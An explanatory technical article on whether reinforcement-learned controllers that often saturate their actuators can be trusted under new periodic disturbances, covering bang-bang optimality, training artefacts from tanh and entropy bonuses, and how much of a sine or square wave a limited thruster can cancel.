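# Can learned controllers that keep hitting their actuator limits be trusted under new periodic disturbances?

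## What is the worry about a controller that keeps hitting its limits?

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system by measuring what the system does and correcting it. A ship's autopilot, for example, compares the ship's heading with its course and moves the rudder. Engineers call the system the plant, and they call the repeated cycle of measurement and correction a feedback loop. Feedback is most useful when something unforeseen pushes on the plant, because the effect appears in the next measurement and the controller can counter it.

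Engineers have traditionally written the correcting rule by hand, but in reinforcement learning a computer finds it by trial and error. This learned rule is called a policy, and it is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. *DOB-Net* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a study of small underwater vehicles in strong waves, uses the standard aim of learning a policy that chooses an action at each time step, based on the current state, to maximize the expected sum of future rewards. Near rewards count for more than distant ones. The reward is a score defined by the designer, and in this study it depends on the vehicle's distance from its target, its speed and the control force it uses.

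### The actuator and its limit

Between the policy and the plant sits an actuator: a motor, a thruster, a hydraulic ram. Every actuator has a largest output. The lecture slides in University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* give two homely cases, a small electric motor that accepts between 0 and 3 volts and a car whose wheels turn at most 30 degrees either way. Write u for the command that the policy issues and u_max for the control limit, the largest force available in either direction. The applied action, which is what the plant receives, is then sat(u):

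- sat(u) = u_max when u is greater than u_max
- sat(u) = u when u lies between −u_max and u_max
- sat(u) = −u_max when u is less than −u_max

*Robust synchronization and policy adaptation for networked heterogeneous agents* (2024) gives the same three cases with separate upper and lower bounds, which also covers lopsided actuators such as the 0-to-3-volt motor. Programmers call this function "clip". *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) defines the part of the command that the clip removes as Δu = u − sat(u), which is zero while the command stays within the limits. When the command exceeds them, the paper treats Δu as one more disturbance, because the plant behaves as though it had received the full command together with an unwanted force of size Δu in the opposite direction.

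A controller is saturated when its command meets or exceeds the control limit. While it is saturated, a slightly larger or smaller command changes nothing at the plant. Johansson, in lecture slides for a control course at KTH in Stockholm, describes the saturated system as operating in open loop, and O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Glossary*, from a book on feedback control for computer systems, calls the control loop "broken". That is a little strong, because the policy still determines the direction of the push and when full force ends. The worry is that within each saturated stretch, the plant gets the same constant force whatever the sensors measure. Feedback is the usual reason for trusting a controller against unforeseen forces, and a controller that is saturated most of the time has feedback only for the rest of it.

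### Periodic disturbances, and two numbers that describe them

A disturbance is any outside force on the plant that the controller did not command. A periodic one repeats itself, and the simplest is a sine wave:

d(t) = A sin(2πft + φ)

Here A is the amplitude, or peak force; f is the frequency in cycles per second; and φ is the phase, which sets where the force is in its cycle at time zero. The waveform is the shape of a single cycle. A square wave and a sine wave with the same amplitude, frequency and phase can load an actuator very differently, because the square wave stays at full force for the whole half-cycle while the sine wave reaches its peak only for an instant. Any periodic force that averages to zero is a sum of sine waves at the basic frequency, called the fundamental, and at its multiples, called harmonics.

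Wang and colleagues' central example is water waves. Waves barely affect a large vehicle in deep water, but a small one inspecting a bridge pile in the shallows may often meet forces greater than its thrusters can counter. They name drones in wind and robot arms with constantly varying loads as similar cases. Gusts are less regular than waves, so researchers often model them as a sum of several sines. Rotating machinery is the most regular source. An off-centre mass m at radius r, turning at angular speed ω, shakes its mounting with a force of amplitude mrω², so doubling the speed quadruples the force. A controller tuned at one speed therefore faces a change in both frequency and strength when the speed changes.

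The demand ratio is the disturbance's peak force divided by the control limit. Wang and colleagues gave their simulated vehicle a limit of 120 newtons along each axis and trained policies in two settings, one with demand ratios of about 1.0–1.2 and the other with ratios of 1.3–1.5. At a ratio of 1.5, the water pushes with 180 newtons at its peak, 60 more than the thrusters can supply, so they cannot fully cancel the disturbance at that moment.

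The saturation share is the fraction of time that the applied action sits at a control limit. Mishra, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation*, call it saturation duty and penalize its square when they tune robot-joint controllers. The demand ratio depends only on the load and the hardware, so an engineer can calculate it before any policy exists. The saturation share also depends on the policy. A high share is unsurprising at a demand ratio of 1.5 but needs explaining at 0.3.

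### Why the record of applied actions is ambiguous

Suppose an engineer's log of the forces the thrusters delivered shows 120 newtons at every wave crest. The table lists four commands that might have produced this log, or one close to it. The last column applies if the command itself is a sine wave.

| Peak command | Peak command as share of limit | Applied action at the peak | Removed by the clip (Δu) | Saturation share |
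|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 N | 90% | 108 N | 0 N | 0% |
| 121.2 N | 101% | 120 N | 1.2 N | 9% |
| 180 N | 150% | 120 N | 60 N | 54% |
| 360 N | 300% | 120 N | 240 N | 78% |

The rows at 101% and 300% have the same entry for the applied action at the peak. In the 101% case, a command 1% smaller would bring the actuator off its limit and restore feedback, while in the 300% case the command would have to shrink by two thirds. Readers therefore can't tell from the peaks how far the policy is from regaining fine control.

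The saturation share in the last column can be used to work out r, the ratio of the command's peak to the limit, only if the shape of the command is known. For a sine-shaped command, the share is 1 − (2/π) arcsin(1/r), which can be solved for r. But a policy that flips between large positive and large negative commands has a saturation share of 100% at both r = 1.01 and r = 3, and the two logs are identical.

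Logging the command as well removes much of the ambiguity, but not all of it. Many policies end in a tanh function, which flattens out towards −1 and 1, so the command is u_max × tanh(z) and can never exceed the limit. An internal value z of 3 gives 99.5% of the limit and a z of 6 gives 99.999%. For these policies, z is the useful quantity to log, because the excess appears only inside the network, and a saturation share needs a tolerance, such as counting anything above 99% of the limit. A large raw command also does not measure the force that the plant needed. Commands of 150 and 360 newtons produce the same motion under a 120-newton limit, and unless the reward penalizes the command itself, they earn the same score, so training does not favor either one.

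Published results do not always let a reader assess Δu. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on damping the vibration of a flexible beam, computes its metrics from the saturated signal. That is the right signal for judging what the beam experienced, but these metrics contain no information about Δu. Mishra and colleagues plot the commanded and saturated effort together in their saturation-heavy test, so a reader can see the gap.

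### Three meanings of "unseen"

The ambiguity would matter less if the disturbance never changed. Because it can change, claims that a policy copes with "unseen" disturbances are naturally reassuring, but "unseen" can mean three different things. As an illustration, an invented training set might contain sine waves with frequencies from 0.1 to 0.3 cycles per second and amplitudes from 120 to 180 newtons.

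- **A new draw from the training range.** A sine at 0.22 cycles per second and 150 newtons, a pair that happened not to come up in training.
- **A value outside the range.** A sine at 0.5 cycles per second, or one at 240 newtons.
- **A new kind of waveform.** A force at 0.22 cycles per second and 150 newtons whose crests are steep and whose troughs are long and flat.

Research on learned control already distinguishes new draws from the training range from values outside it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) calls these interpolation and extrapolation and builds test environments to separate them. In its pendulum task, the "random" version draws the pendulum's length and mass from 0.75 to 1.25 times the default, and the "extreme" version draws them from 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 times the default. The paper varies the plant and not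 outside forces, but the same scheme works for the amplitude and frequency of a wave.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) separates factors whose values have an order, such as friction, from factors that are categories. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training before the test. Frequency and amplitude have an order, since 0.5 lies beyond 0.3 in a known direction, while waveforms such as sine, square and sawtooth are more like categories. In the survey's ranking of difficulty, interpolation along an ordered factor is probably the easiest case, extrapolation along an ordered factor is harder, and extrapolation to a new category is hardest.

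They also describe a case in which each value is within the training range but the combination is new. For example, if training pairs strong waves with low frequencies and weak waves with high ones, it doesn't include strong waves with high frequencies. A test set that checks amplitude and frequency separately will miss this gap.

Success on new draws is weak evidence about the other cases, partly for a statistical reason. Training raises the average reward over a distribution of disturbances, and a test on new draws from that distribution estimates the same average. Kirk and colleagues consider such a test a sensible minimum and better than re-running the training cases, but they think it shows little more than that the controller has not memorised those cases. The training data do not constrain the network's output outside the range they cover, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect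 ordinary reinforcement learning to extrapolate correctly to wholly unseen values without prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about the variation or adaptation during deployment.

Clipping makes this problem worse because it can hide differences between policies. One policy trained on the invented training set might infer the wave's timing from recent motion and push at full force against each crest. Another might simply push at full force against whichever way the vehicle is drifting. Over slow waves, the two might apply nearly the same forces and earn nearly the same scores, and testing them on a thousand new draws of slow waves would not distinguish them. At 0.5 cycles per second, however, the second policy may push too late because it waits for drift. Without clipping, their different commands would have produced different motion in the original test.

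Researchers are still working on how to make controllers generalize beyond their training cases. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) approximates the plant and the reward as linear functions of the changing parameters near a training case, then uses this approximation to generate artificial data for neighbouring cases. This suits modest changes in amplitude or frequency where the plant responds smoothly. However, switching from a sine to a square wave is not obviously a small change in any parameter, and sat(u) has a corner at the actuator limit, where a linear approximation is least accurate.

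Real test data often differ from the training data in more than one way. Wang and colleagues trained on sums of three sines, then tested on forces derived from waves recorded in a water tank, whose amplitudes went outside the training range. This test is closer to real sea conditions than one using more sines would be. But the recordings differ from the training set in both strength and shape, so a single score can't be used to tell which difference a policy handled well or badly.

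### Two readings of a saturated record

Frequent saturation can be the correct response to a strong load. When a wave pushes with 180 newtons and the thrusters can give only 120, holding some thrust back at the crest will usually let the vehicle drift further. For certain goals, the mathematically best control uses only the two extremes, which is called bang-bang control. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, notes that the conventional way to avoid saturation is to fit an oversized actuator, which costs more, uses more energy and adds weight. For thrusters, that extra capacity would be needed only in the worst weather. Allowing saturation, with a design that keeps the system stable through it, gets more from a smaller actuator.

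The worry is that a controller keeps hitting its limits because of a fault in the policy or the hardware. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes a training failure in which overly large learning steps drive the network into the flat ends of tanh, where the slope is close to zero. Learning then slows, and the policy responds to small tracking errors with violent corrections. The choice of objective can have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues warn that scoring a controller on tracking error alone favours aggressive settings that exploit saturation.

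An undersized actuator is a separate fault that can occur even when the policy is flawless. Better software can prevent the overshoot that follows saturation, according to the Illinois slides, but the response is still slower because of the actuator's physical limits. A system can also become undersized in service. If a vehicle loses half its thrust, the demand ratio doubles even if the sea stays the same.

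The applied actions alone fit each of these accounts, and the accounts call for different remedies: leave the policy alone, retrain it, or buy a bigger motor. Telling them apart takes evidence of other kinds. The cheapest is the raw command, or the value that enters the tanh, logged next to the applied action. Another is a run with the disturbance turned down well below the control limit. A policy that was saturating because of the load should then spend much less time at its limits, whereas one stuck in the flat ends of tanh will probably go on slamming between them. (If the reward puts no price on force, bang-bang control may be right even in calm water, so the comparison has to use the reward that the designer actually wants.)

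A full-knowledge baseline is even more informative. An optimiser computes this control sequence knowing the whole disturbance in advance, under the same control limit. Wang and colleagues include one to mark the ideal case, but acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to any controller that must work without foresight. If the baseline saturates at about the same moments and leaves about the same error, the policy was doing nearly all that the actuator allowed. If the baseline does far better, force was available and the policy misused it or lacked the information to time it. If even the baseline misses the accuracy that the job requires, the actuator is too small and more training will not help. Each conclusion holds only for the disturbance tested, so the engineer has to repeat the comparison on held-out frequencies, amplitudes and waveforms, changing one of these at a time.

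## Why do trained policies end up at their limits?

A policy may use full force because that earns the most reward, because the training method pushed the network's outputs to the limits, or because the disturbance is stronger than the actuator. These causes can occur together, but each gives a different reason to expect good or bad behaviour when the periodic disturbance changes.

### When full force is the best action

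Optimal control theory has a standard tool for working out the best action, Pontryagin's maximum principle. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, used it to explain why trained policies so often prefer extreme actions. Scale the action a so that +1 and −1 are the two control limits, and suppose that the plant's state s, such as its position and speed, changes according to

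ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1

Here f describes how the plant moves by itself, and g describes how strongly the action moves it. Both can be complicated functions of the state, but the action enters linearly, so doubling the thrust doubles its effect. The designer wants to maximize the total over time of r(s) − c(a), where r(s) rewards good states and c(a) penalizes acting.

The principle introduces a quantity p(t), the costate, which measures how much the total future reward would rise if something nudged each part of the state slightly. With p in hand, the problem splits into a separate problem for each instant. The optimal action has to maximize the Hamiltonian:

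H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

Only two terms contain a. Writing q = p·g(s) for the future reward gained per unit of action, the controller has to choose the a that maximizes qa − c(a). The answer depends on the cost:

- **No action cost.** The expression qa is a straight line in a, so its highest point is at one end. The best action is +1 when q is positive and −1 when q is negative, which is bang-bang control.
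- **Absolute-value cost.** The expression is qa minus the size of a, which is two straight lines meeting at a = 0. Zero is best while q lies between −1 and 1, and full force in the direction of q is best beyond that. Engineers call this bang-off-bang control.
- **Squared cost.** The expression qa − a² is a curve that peaks at a = q/2. The best action therefore grows smoothly with q and reaches the limit only when q is at least 2 in size.

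| Action cost | q = 0.6 | q = 1.4 | q = 3 | q = −1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Squared | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |

Even with a squared cost on force, the best action is at its limit when q is large. If the cost has weight k, the best action becomes q/(2k), so a small k produces something close to bang-bang control.

An outside force d(t) adds a term p·d to the Hamiltonian. This term doesn't contain a, so the three rules still hold, and the wave affects only q and therefore the timing. The same reasoning applies to an opponent who chooses the disturbance. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses the fact that when the dynamics are linear in both the control and the disturbance, the optimal choices of both are bang-bang. Its training method compares the estimated values of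 each actuator's two extremes and uses the results to construct examples for the policy network to copy. A policy trained this way has a high saturation share by design.

The exception is q = 0, where the principle does not determine the action. A period with q = 0 is called a singular arc. Suppose an underwater vehicle is holding its position against a wave that its thrusters can overcome, and the reward counts only position error. Once the vehicle is at rest on its target, no nudge would improve the reward, so q is zero. Staying there requires thrust equal and opposite to the wave force at every moment, which takes graded actions. Bang-bang optimality can therefore explain full thrust on the way to the target, but not full thrust at every crest when the demand ratio is 0.3. A controller that has only the two extremes can approximate the graded force by switching rapidly between them, which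 engineers call chattering.

### Do trained policies need anything but the extremes?

Seyde and colleagues tested how far this theory applies to reinforcement learning. Most policies for continuous control output the mean and spread of a Gaussian, or bell curve, for each actuator and draw the action from it. In four algorithms prominent at the time, the researchers replaced the Gaussian with a Bernoulli distribution, a weighted coin toss between the smallest and largest action. PPO, SAC and MPO learn by trial and error without a model of the plant, while DreamerV2 learns a model from images and trains the policy inside it. The simulated tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite and included swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, and making a dog, a humanoid and a four-legged robot walk or run.

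The coin-toss policies did about as well as the Gaussian ones on most tasks. One exception, consistent with the table above, was cart-pole swing-up, where the reward penalizes the squared action. The coin-toss policy swung the pole up and balanced it but kept incurring the penalty because it had no small actions to choose. The coin-toss version of SAC also did worse on the cart-pole tasks, and the coin-toss version of DreamerV2 did poorly at spinning the object.

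These scores show that extreme actions often suffice, but not that ordinary policies use them. To check this, Seyde and colleagues took Gaussian policies trained with MPO and sorted their actions from 1,000 time steps into 11 bins per actuator. On the finger, two-legged walker and four-legged tasks, the actions were concentrated at the ends of the range, although the policies could output any value in between. The cart-pole policy used near-maximum force to swing the pole up and almost none to balance it.

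Coin-toss policies might also score well because large actions increase exploration during training, which could make up for a crude final controller. To separate exploration from the quality of the final controller, the researchers trained two new policies to copy a finished Gaussian policy, the teacher. One was Gaussian, and the other was a coin-toss policy that learned from the teacher's actions after they were rounded to the nearest extreme. The two performed similarly on every task except the humanoid, so the teacher's intermediate actions had contributed little to its score on the other tasks.

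Exploration also matters. In experiments with rare rewards and an added squared action cost, the Gaussian policies learned to save effort and ended with a return of zero. The coin-toss policies couldn't save effort, so they kept moving, found the reward and solved the tasks. Extreme actions can therefore be useful in training even where the finished controller should avoid them.

The study also took seriously the objection that bang-bang control might be fragile. The researchers changed the mass, body shape, and friction or damping of three simulated systems, and found that both kinds of policy learned about equally well under each change. These were policies trained in the changed conditions, so the result is about learning and not about meeting a change unprepared. A second test did apply new faults to finished policies:

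- fewer control updates, down to a tenth of the usual rate on the cart-pole
- sensors that froze or read zero for five steps at a time
- sensor readings that arrived six steps late
- random noise on the sensor readings

Again, the two kinds of policy lost similar amounts of performance. The paper suggests that the robot's body smooths the abrupt pushes by acting as a low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones.

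They then retrained Gaussian policies on the walker and the four-legged robot with penalties on large actions, abrupt changes, or both. The penalties reduced bang-bang behaviour but made the policies only slightly more robust to the sensor faults, and on the four-legged robot they sometimes lowered performance as measured by the original reward. Saturation on its own is therefore poor evidence of fragility, at least against the faults in this study.

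None of these tests applied an external periodic force, and their results don't easily transfer to one. A delayed or noisy sensor disrupts the timing of an action but leaves the actuator's full strength available, while resisting a wave uses some of that strength. The low-pass argument is also weaker here, because a heavy vehicle may smooth out thrusters that switch many times a second, but a wave with a period of several seconds is slow enough to move it.

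The more recent *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) starts with only the two extreme actions for each actuator and is designed to add finer actions where the learned estimate of future reward indicates they would help.

### A saturated policy can still be a bad one

A high saturation share is not reliable evidence of success, even when the best policy for a task is bang-bang. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, reports an experiment that shows why. A frictionless cart had to reach the centre of a track and nearly stop there, and it lost one point for each time step it took. The optimal policy always uses full thrust, first in one direction and then, after a single switch, in the other.

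Ordinary SAC scored an average of −31.6 over ten training runs, close to the −30.3 of a reference controller that used the optimal switching rule, though it commanded at least 90% of the limit in only 32% of time steps. Shamass then added a term to the training objective that pushed the policy towards whichever limit currently looked better. The new policy commanded at least 90% of the limit in 99% of time steps, but it had not learned when to switch between limits. Its average score fell to −195.5, and the cart reached its goal in 2% of attempts.

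To interpret such scores, Shamass ran the optimal switching rule with the thrust capped at various fractions of the limit. Ordinary SAC matched the rule capped at about 90%, while the policy that was saturated 99% of the time did no better than the rule capped at about 30%. This is a toy problem with a single actuator and no disturbance, but its simplicity makes the result easy to interpret. A saturation share measures how often a policy pushes hard, not whether it pushes at the right time, and a change in wave frequency could disrupt that timing.

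### How training can push a policy to its limits

The simplest training artefact comes from clipping. A Gaussian is unbounded, so some sampled actions fall outside the actuator's range, and the software clips them to the limit. According to *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a study of a pipeline-following underwater vehicle, clipping sets the policy gradient (the signal used to adjust the network) to zero for these samples. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that in one type of policy, clipping affected so many actions that it prevented useful exploration and often made training fail.

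The gradient vanishes completely only in algorithms that compute it through the applied action. Common versions of PPO learn from the action as sampled, before it is clipped to the actuator limit. They have a milder problem because all commands beyond the limit receive the same reward.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*. They used PPO to train a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. The policy scored well, but 89% of its muscle commands were within 5% of a limit, compared with about 10% for a version of the same skeleton with 14 motors. Removing the muscles' response delay or making them tense and relax at the same speed changed almost nothing, although the researchers had first suspected that muscle physics was the cause.

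Changing the probability distribution did make a large difference. With a Beta distribution, which covers only the allowed range and so needs no clipping, 15% of commands were near a limit, and the average score rose from 12,389 to 13,698. So the walking task didn't require the saturation, most of which came from how the policy represented its actions.

He and colleagues also tested whether the Gaussian was too wide or its mean was in the wrong place, by recalculating the trained policy's actions in the states it had visited. When they removed the random spread, 84% of commands were still near a limit, and 82% of the means were outside the allowed range. When they kept the spread but moved the mean to the middle of the range, 78% of commands were near a limit. Either problem alone was therefore enough to put most commands near a limit.

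The entropy bonus, which rewards randomness to keep a policy exploring, is part of the explanation. For a Gaussian, the entropy is the sum of log σ over the actuators plus a constant, where σ is the spread. The mean doesn't appear in this formula, so the bonus always pushes the spread outwards and never corrects a mean that has drifted far from zero. Some algorithms instead measure the entropy of the action, tanh z, where z is the value drawn from the Gaussian. This adds the average of log(1 − tanh² z) to the formula, and the slope of that term with respect to the mean is −2 times the average of tanh z, so the bonus also pushes the mean back towards zero.

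He and colleagues trained otherwise matching tanh policies with each kind of bonus and with no bonus, on the walking task and on a task where a simulated dog has to stand.

| Entropy bonus | Walking: near a limit | Walking: score | Dog: near a limit | Dog: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured before tanh | 71% | 13,829 | 46% | 470 |
| None | 30% | 16,011 | 24% | 464 |
| Measured after tanh | 19% | 15,539 | 5% | 594 |

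The settings rank in the same order by saturation on both tasks, but their order by score changes. The evidence comes from three PPO training runs per setting, all in simulation. It is still enough to show that a bookkeeping choice in the training code can more than triple the saturation share with the task and the actuator unchanged.

### Why a policy may stay there

Using tanh avoids the hard edge of clipping, but its slope, 1 − tanh² z, shrinks quickly near the limits. The slope is 0.19 at 90% of the limit and 0.02 at 99%. Training multiplies the gradient by this slope, so corrections are small when commands are near the limits. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) found that 46.4% of samples from a policy trained with SAC had a slope below 0.05, which corresponds to commands above 97% of the limit.

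*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that exploration also weakens, because random changes in a large z hardly alter the output of the tanh. On a 120-newton thruster, moving z from 3 to 5 changes the force by about 0.6 newtons. A policy in this region can vary z widely without trying a noticeably gentler push, so it doesn't learn whether one would work better. The paper's remedy is to clip z before it enters the tanh.

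*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* gives the clearest account of a policy getting stuck at its limits. It describes a simulated air vehicle whose controller learned while flying. The controller had to track a sine wave in angle of attack, the angle between the vehicle and the oncoming air, with a peak of 10 degrees and a period of 10 seconds. One network chose a pitch rate, and a second moved the control surface to achieve it. With the standard learning method, the values entering the final tanh reached 7.5–10 in the first network and 5–7.5 in the second. Both networks commanded nearly full output once the tracking error exceeded about 0.1 degrees for the angle of attack or 0.1 degrees per second for the pitch rate.

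At z = 7.5, the slope of tanh is about one millionth, so corrections are too small to be of much practical use, and the paper calls saturation irreversible. It attributes this to large learning steps and the lack of any penalty on abrupt changes in action. With such a penalty, the tanh inputs settled within ±0.6 and ±0.4, and the control surface stayed within about 6 degrees of neutral, out of an available 20. Tracking also improved, so the task had not needed the full range and the saturation was an artefact of training.

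"Irreversible" is probably too strong in general. Shamass's ordinary SAC policy faced the same vanishing slope and still came close to the optimum. Shamass argues that a small slope slows learning without changing where it ends up, because the slope scales everything that passes through the tanh. SAC also measures entropy after the tanh, which adds the inward pull that He and colleagues identified, whereas the flight controller's objective had no entropy term. Whether a policy can escape from its limits depends on the algorithm and on how far z is from zero.

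### When the disturbance is too strong

The remaining cause is a disturbance stronger than the actuators can counter, which can saturate even a sound policy trained with an ordinary reward. At a demand ratio of 1.5, the highest in Wang and colleagues' training settings, a controller that commands a force equal and opposite to a sine-wave disturbance is saturated more than half the time. The best achievable policy may saturate for even longer, because the vehicle drifts while the wave overpowers it and then needs extra force to return.

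Training under a load too strong for the actuator can also create an artefact. As long as more force would help, the gradient keeps raising z, the input to the tanh, even after the actuator has reached its limit. Unless an entropy bonus or a penalty counteracts this, z may move far into the flat part of the tanh. A policy trained only in heavy seas could then keep switching between its limits in a mild swell, even though it has ample thrust for those conditions. Disturbance-observer networks, which estimate the wave from past motion, give the policy better information but don't remove this flat region.

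### Telling the causes apart

The log of raw commands and the run in a weaker wave already help to distinguish overload from a training artefact. Saturation may also be the optimal behaviour if the reward has little or no penalty on force, at least while the plant is moving towards its target. Constant saturation needs another explanation if the reward includes a substantial squared penalty on force.

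Recalculating the commands without the random spread, as He and colleagues did, takes little extra work and helps explain the saturation. If most commands move off the limits, the policy mainly has too much exploration noise. If they stay there, the means are extreme, and reducing the noise won't help. The engineer should also log the policy with random sampling on or off, whichever will be used on the real plant. The most saturated tanh policy on the walking task scored 13,829 with sampling on and only 899 with it off, so the two versions are in effect different controllers.

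Retraining gives stronger evidence because it changes one suspected cause at a time.

| Suspected cause | What to change before retraining | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Full force is optimal | Add a cost on force | Saturation falls, and so does the score on the original reward |
| Training artefact | Use a Beta distribution, measure entropy after tanh, or take smaller learning steps | Saturation falls, and the score holds or improves |
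| Overload | In simulation, raise the control limit above the peak disturbance | Commands peak near the disturbance's strength and seldom reach the new limit |

Raising the limit is especially useful for a vehicle that has to hold its position. Suppose the wave force peaks at 180 newtons and the simulated limit is raised from 120 to 240. A policy that hit the old limit only because it needed more force should now peak at around 180. If it instead jumps to 240 at every crest, either the reward favours extreme outputs or the behaviour is a training artefact, and the other two experiments can distinguish between these causes.

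Each of these comparisons needs more than one retrained policy. On the humanoid task, Seyde and colleagues found that bang-bang behaviour varied between actuators and between training runs that differed only in their random seed. If policies from some seeds saturate and others don't, but all score the same, the task does not require saturation.

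## How much of a periodic disturbance can a limited actuator cancel?

The actuator's limit and the plant's response to force cap the size of the periodic disturbance that any controller can cancel, whether learned or hand-written. For simple plants, an engineer can calculate this maximum by hand before training. It is quite different for a body that floats freely, a body on a spring, and a body that falls over unless held up.

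### A free platform under a sine wave

Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, examined what a DOB-Net-type policy had learned, using a simulated underwater platform scaled down to 1 kilogram. Its thrusters can push with up to 2 newtons in either direction along each axis. The disturbance on each axis is a sine wave with a peak of 2.6 to 3 newtons and a period of 4 to 8 seconds. For example, a disturbance on one axis with a peak of 2.8 newtons and a period of 4 seconds has a demand ratio of 1.4.

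The platform has no spring to pull it back and no drag, so its acceleration is simply force divided by mass. A sine-shaped force of amplitude F then produces a sine-shaped swing of amplitude

X = F/(mω²)

where m is the mass and ω = 2πf is the angular frequency, here 1.571 radians per second. Without control, the platform swings 2.8/2.467 = 1.13 metres each way. (If it starts at rest just as the wave force passes through zero, it also drifts away at an average of 1.8 metres per second. A controller has to stop that drift once, and the figures below leave this out.)

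Now suppose that a controller knows the wave exactly and commands an equal and opposite force. The command peaks at 2.8 newtons and the thrusters flatten it at 2. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems with Nonlinear Functions* (2010), a set of lecture notes, derives how much of the fundamental survives this clipping. Write the command as A sin θ, where θ = ωt is the position in the cycle, and let r = u_max/A. The clip takes over wherever the size of sin θ exceeds r. To get the size of the fundamental, multiply the applied action by sin θ, average over a cycle and double the result. As a fraction of the command's amplitude, this comes to

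(2/π)[arcsin r + r√(1 − r²)]

In the example, r is 0.714, so the two terms in the bracket are 0.796 and 0.500, and the fraction cancelled is 0.82. The thrusters therefore supply 2.31 newtons at the disturbance frequency and leave 0.49 newtons uncancelled, which moves the platform 0.20 metres each way.

Engineers call this fraction the describing function of the clip. It leaves out the harmonics, which assumes that the plant responds much less to fast forces than to slow ones. That is a good assumption here, because the platform moves only a ninth as far under a force at three times the frequency. Including every harmonic raises the largest excursion only slightly, to 0.21 metres.

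### Why a square wave does better

The clipped sine keeps the thrusters at their limit for 49% of the cycle and below it for the rest. A controller could instead push against the wave at full force throughout each half-cycle, reversing when the wave does. The thrust would then be a square wave whose fundamental has an amplitude of 4u_max/π, or 2.55 newtons. The fundamental can exceed the thrusters' 2-newton limit because the square wave's other harmonics offset part of its peak, keeping the total thrust at 2 newtons.

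A square wave that switches between full thrust in each direction has the largest fundamental of any thrust pattern within the limit. The amplitude of the fundamental is twice the average of thrust times sin θ over a cycle, and that average is largest when the thrust is always at its limit and has the same sign as sin θ. Since the average size of sin θ is 2/π, the largest possible amplitude is 4/π times the thrust limit.

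The square wave leaves 0.25 newtons of the disturbance's fundamental uncancelled, which makes the platform swing by 0.10 metres. It also adds a third harmonic of 0.85 newtons, but this moves the platform by only 0.04 metres because it reverses three times as often as the fundamental.

| Thrust pattern | Fundamental left over | Swing at the fundamental | Largest excursion, all harmonics | Saturation share |
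|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80 N | 1.13 m | 1.13 m | 0% |
| Equal and opposite, then clipped | 0.49 N | 0.20 m | 0.21 m | 49% |
| Square wave | 0.25 N | 0.10 m | 0.13 m | 100% |

The square wave doubles the share of time spent at the actuator's limits and roughly halves the swing. If the reward depends mainly on position error, constantly switching between the limits is the right response to this wave, provided that the controller times the switches well. A change of frequency can make it mistime them.

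Lu and Liu found something like this behaviour in their trained policy. They simplified the network until they could list its internal states, then kept the states it visited in at least 17 of 20 test runs, each with different waves. Of the six states that remained, one was the starting state, with almost no thrust, and the other five had the thrusters at their limits on all three axes. In 14 of the 20 runs, the policy settled into a cycle among these states, with its full-force pushes in step with the waves.

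This is decent evidence that the policy had learned when to push. We can't tell from it how close the policy came to the ceiling, because Lu and Liu plotted the thrust only at the key states, and both a clipped sine and a square wave are at full force around the crests. The simplified network's reward was also about 12% lower than the original's, so the original may have used gradations that the simplified one lacks.

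### The threshold at 4/π

A thruster can completely cancel a sine-shaped disturbance up to a demand ratio (the disturbance's peak divided by the thruster's maximum force) of 1. Between 1 and 4/π, about 1.27, it can still cancel the whole fundamental but adds harmonics in doing so. Above 4/π, part of the fundamental always remains. Every wave in Lu and Liu's range is above this threshold, since the weakest has a peak of 2.6 newtons and the thrusters can produce a fundamental of at most 2.55 newtons. If each disturbance were a single sine, Wang and colleagues' milder training setting would fall below the threshold and their stronger one above it.

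In the middle range, the controller has to command a higher peak than the disturbance's. For example, a wave with a peak of 2.4 newtons gives a 2-newton thruster a demand ratio of 1.2. Clipping removes 8% of the fundamental from an equal and opposite command. To produce the full 2.4 newtons of fundamental, the controller has to command a sine with a peak of 3.5 newtons. A raw command well above the disturbance can therefore be correct, and finding one in the log doesn't necessarily mean that training has gone wrong.

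The threshold of 4/π also applies only to sines. If the 2.8-newton disturbance were a square wave, its fundamental would be 3.57 newtons, and the best possible thrust would be another square wave that leaves 0.8 newtons uncancelled throughout. The platform would then move 0.40 metres each way, three times as far as under the sine. A triangular wave with the same peak has a fundamental of only 2.27 newtons, which the thrusters can cancel entirely. All three disturbances have a demand ratio of 1.4, so the ratio is useful as a first number, but the amount the thrusters can cancel also depends heavily on the waveform.

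### What a slower wave does to a free platform

Halving the frequency quadruples the displacement because the swing formula has ω² in the denominator. The leftover force pushes the platform one way for twice as long, so the platform reaches twice the speed and travels for twice as long before turning back. With an 8-second period, the platform swings 4.54 metres without control, 0.80 metres with the clipped sine and 0.41 metres with the square wave.

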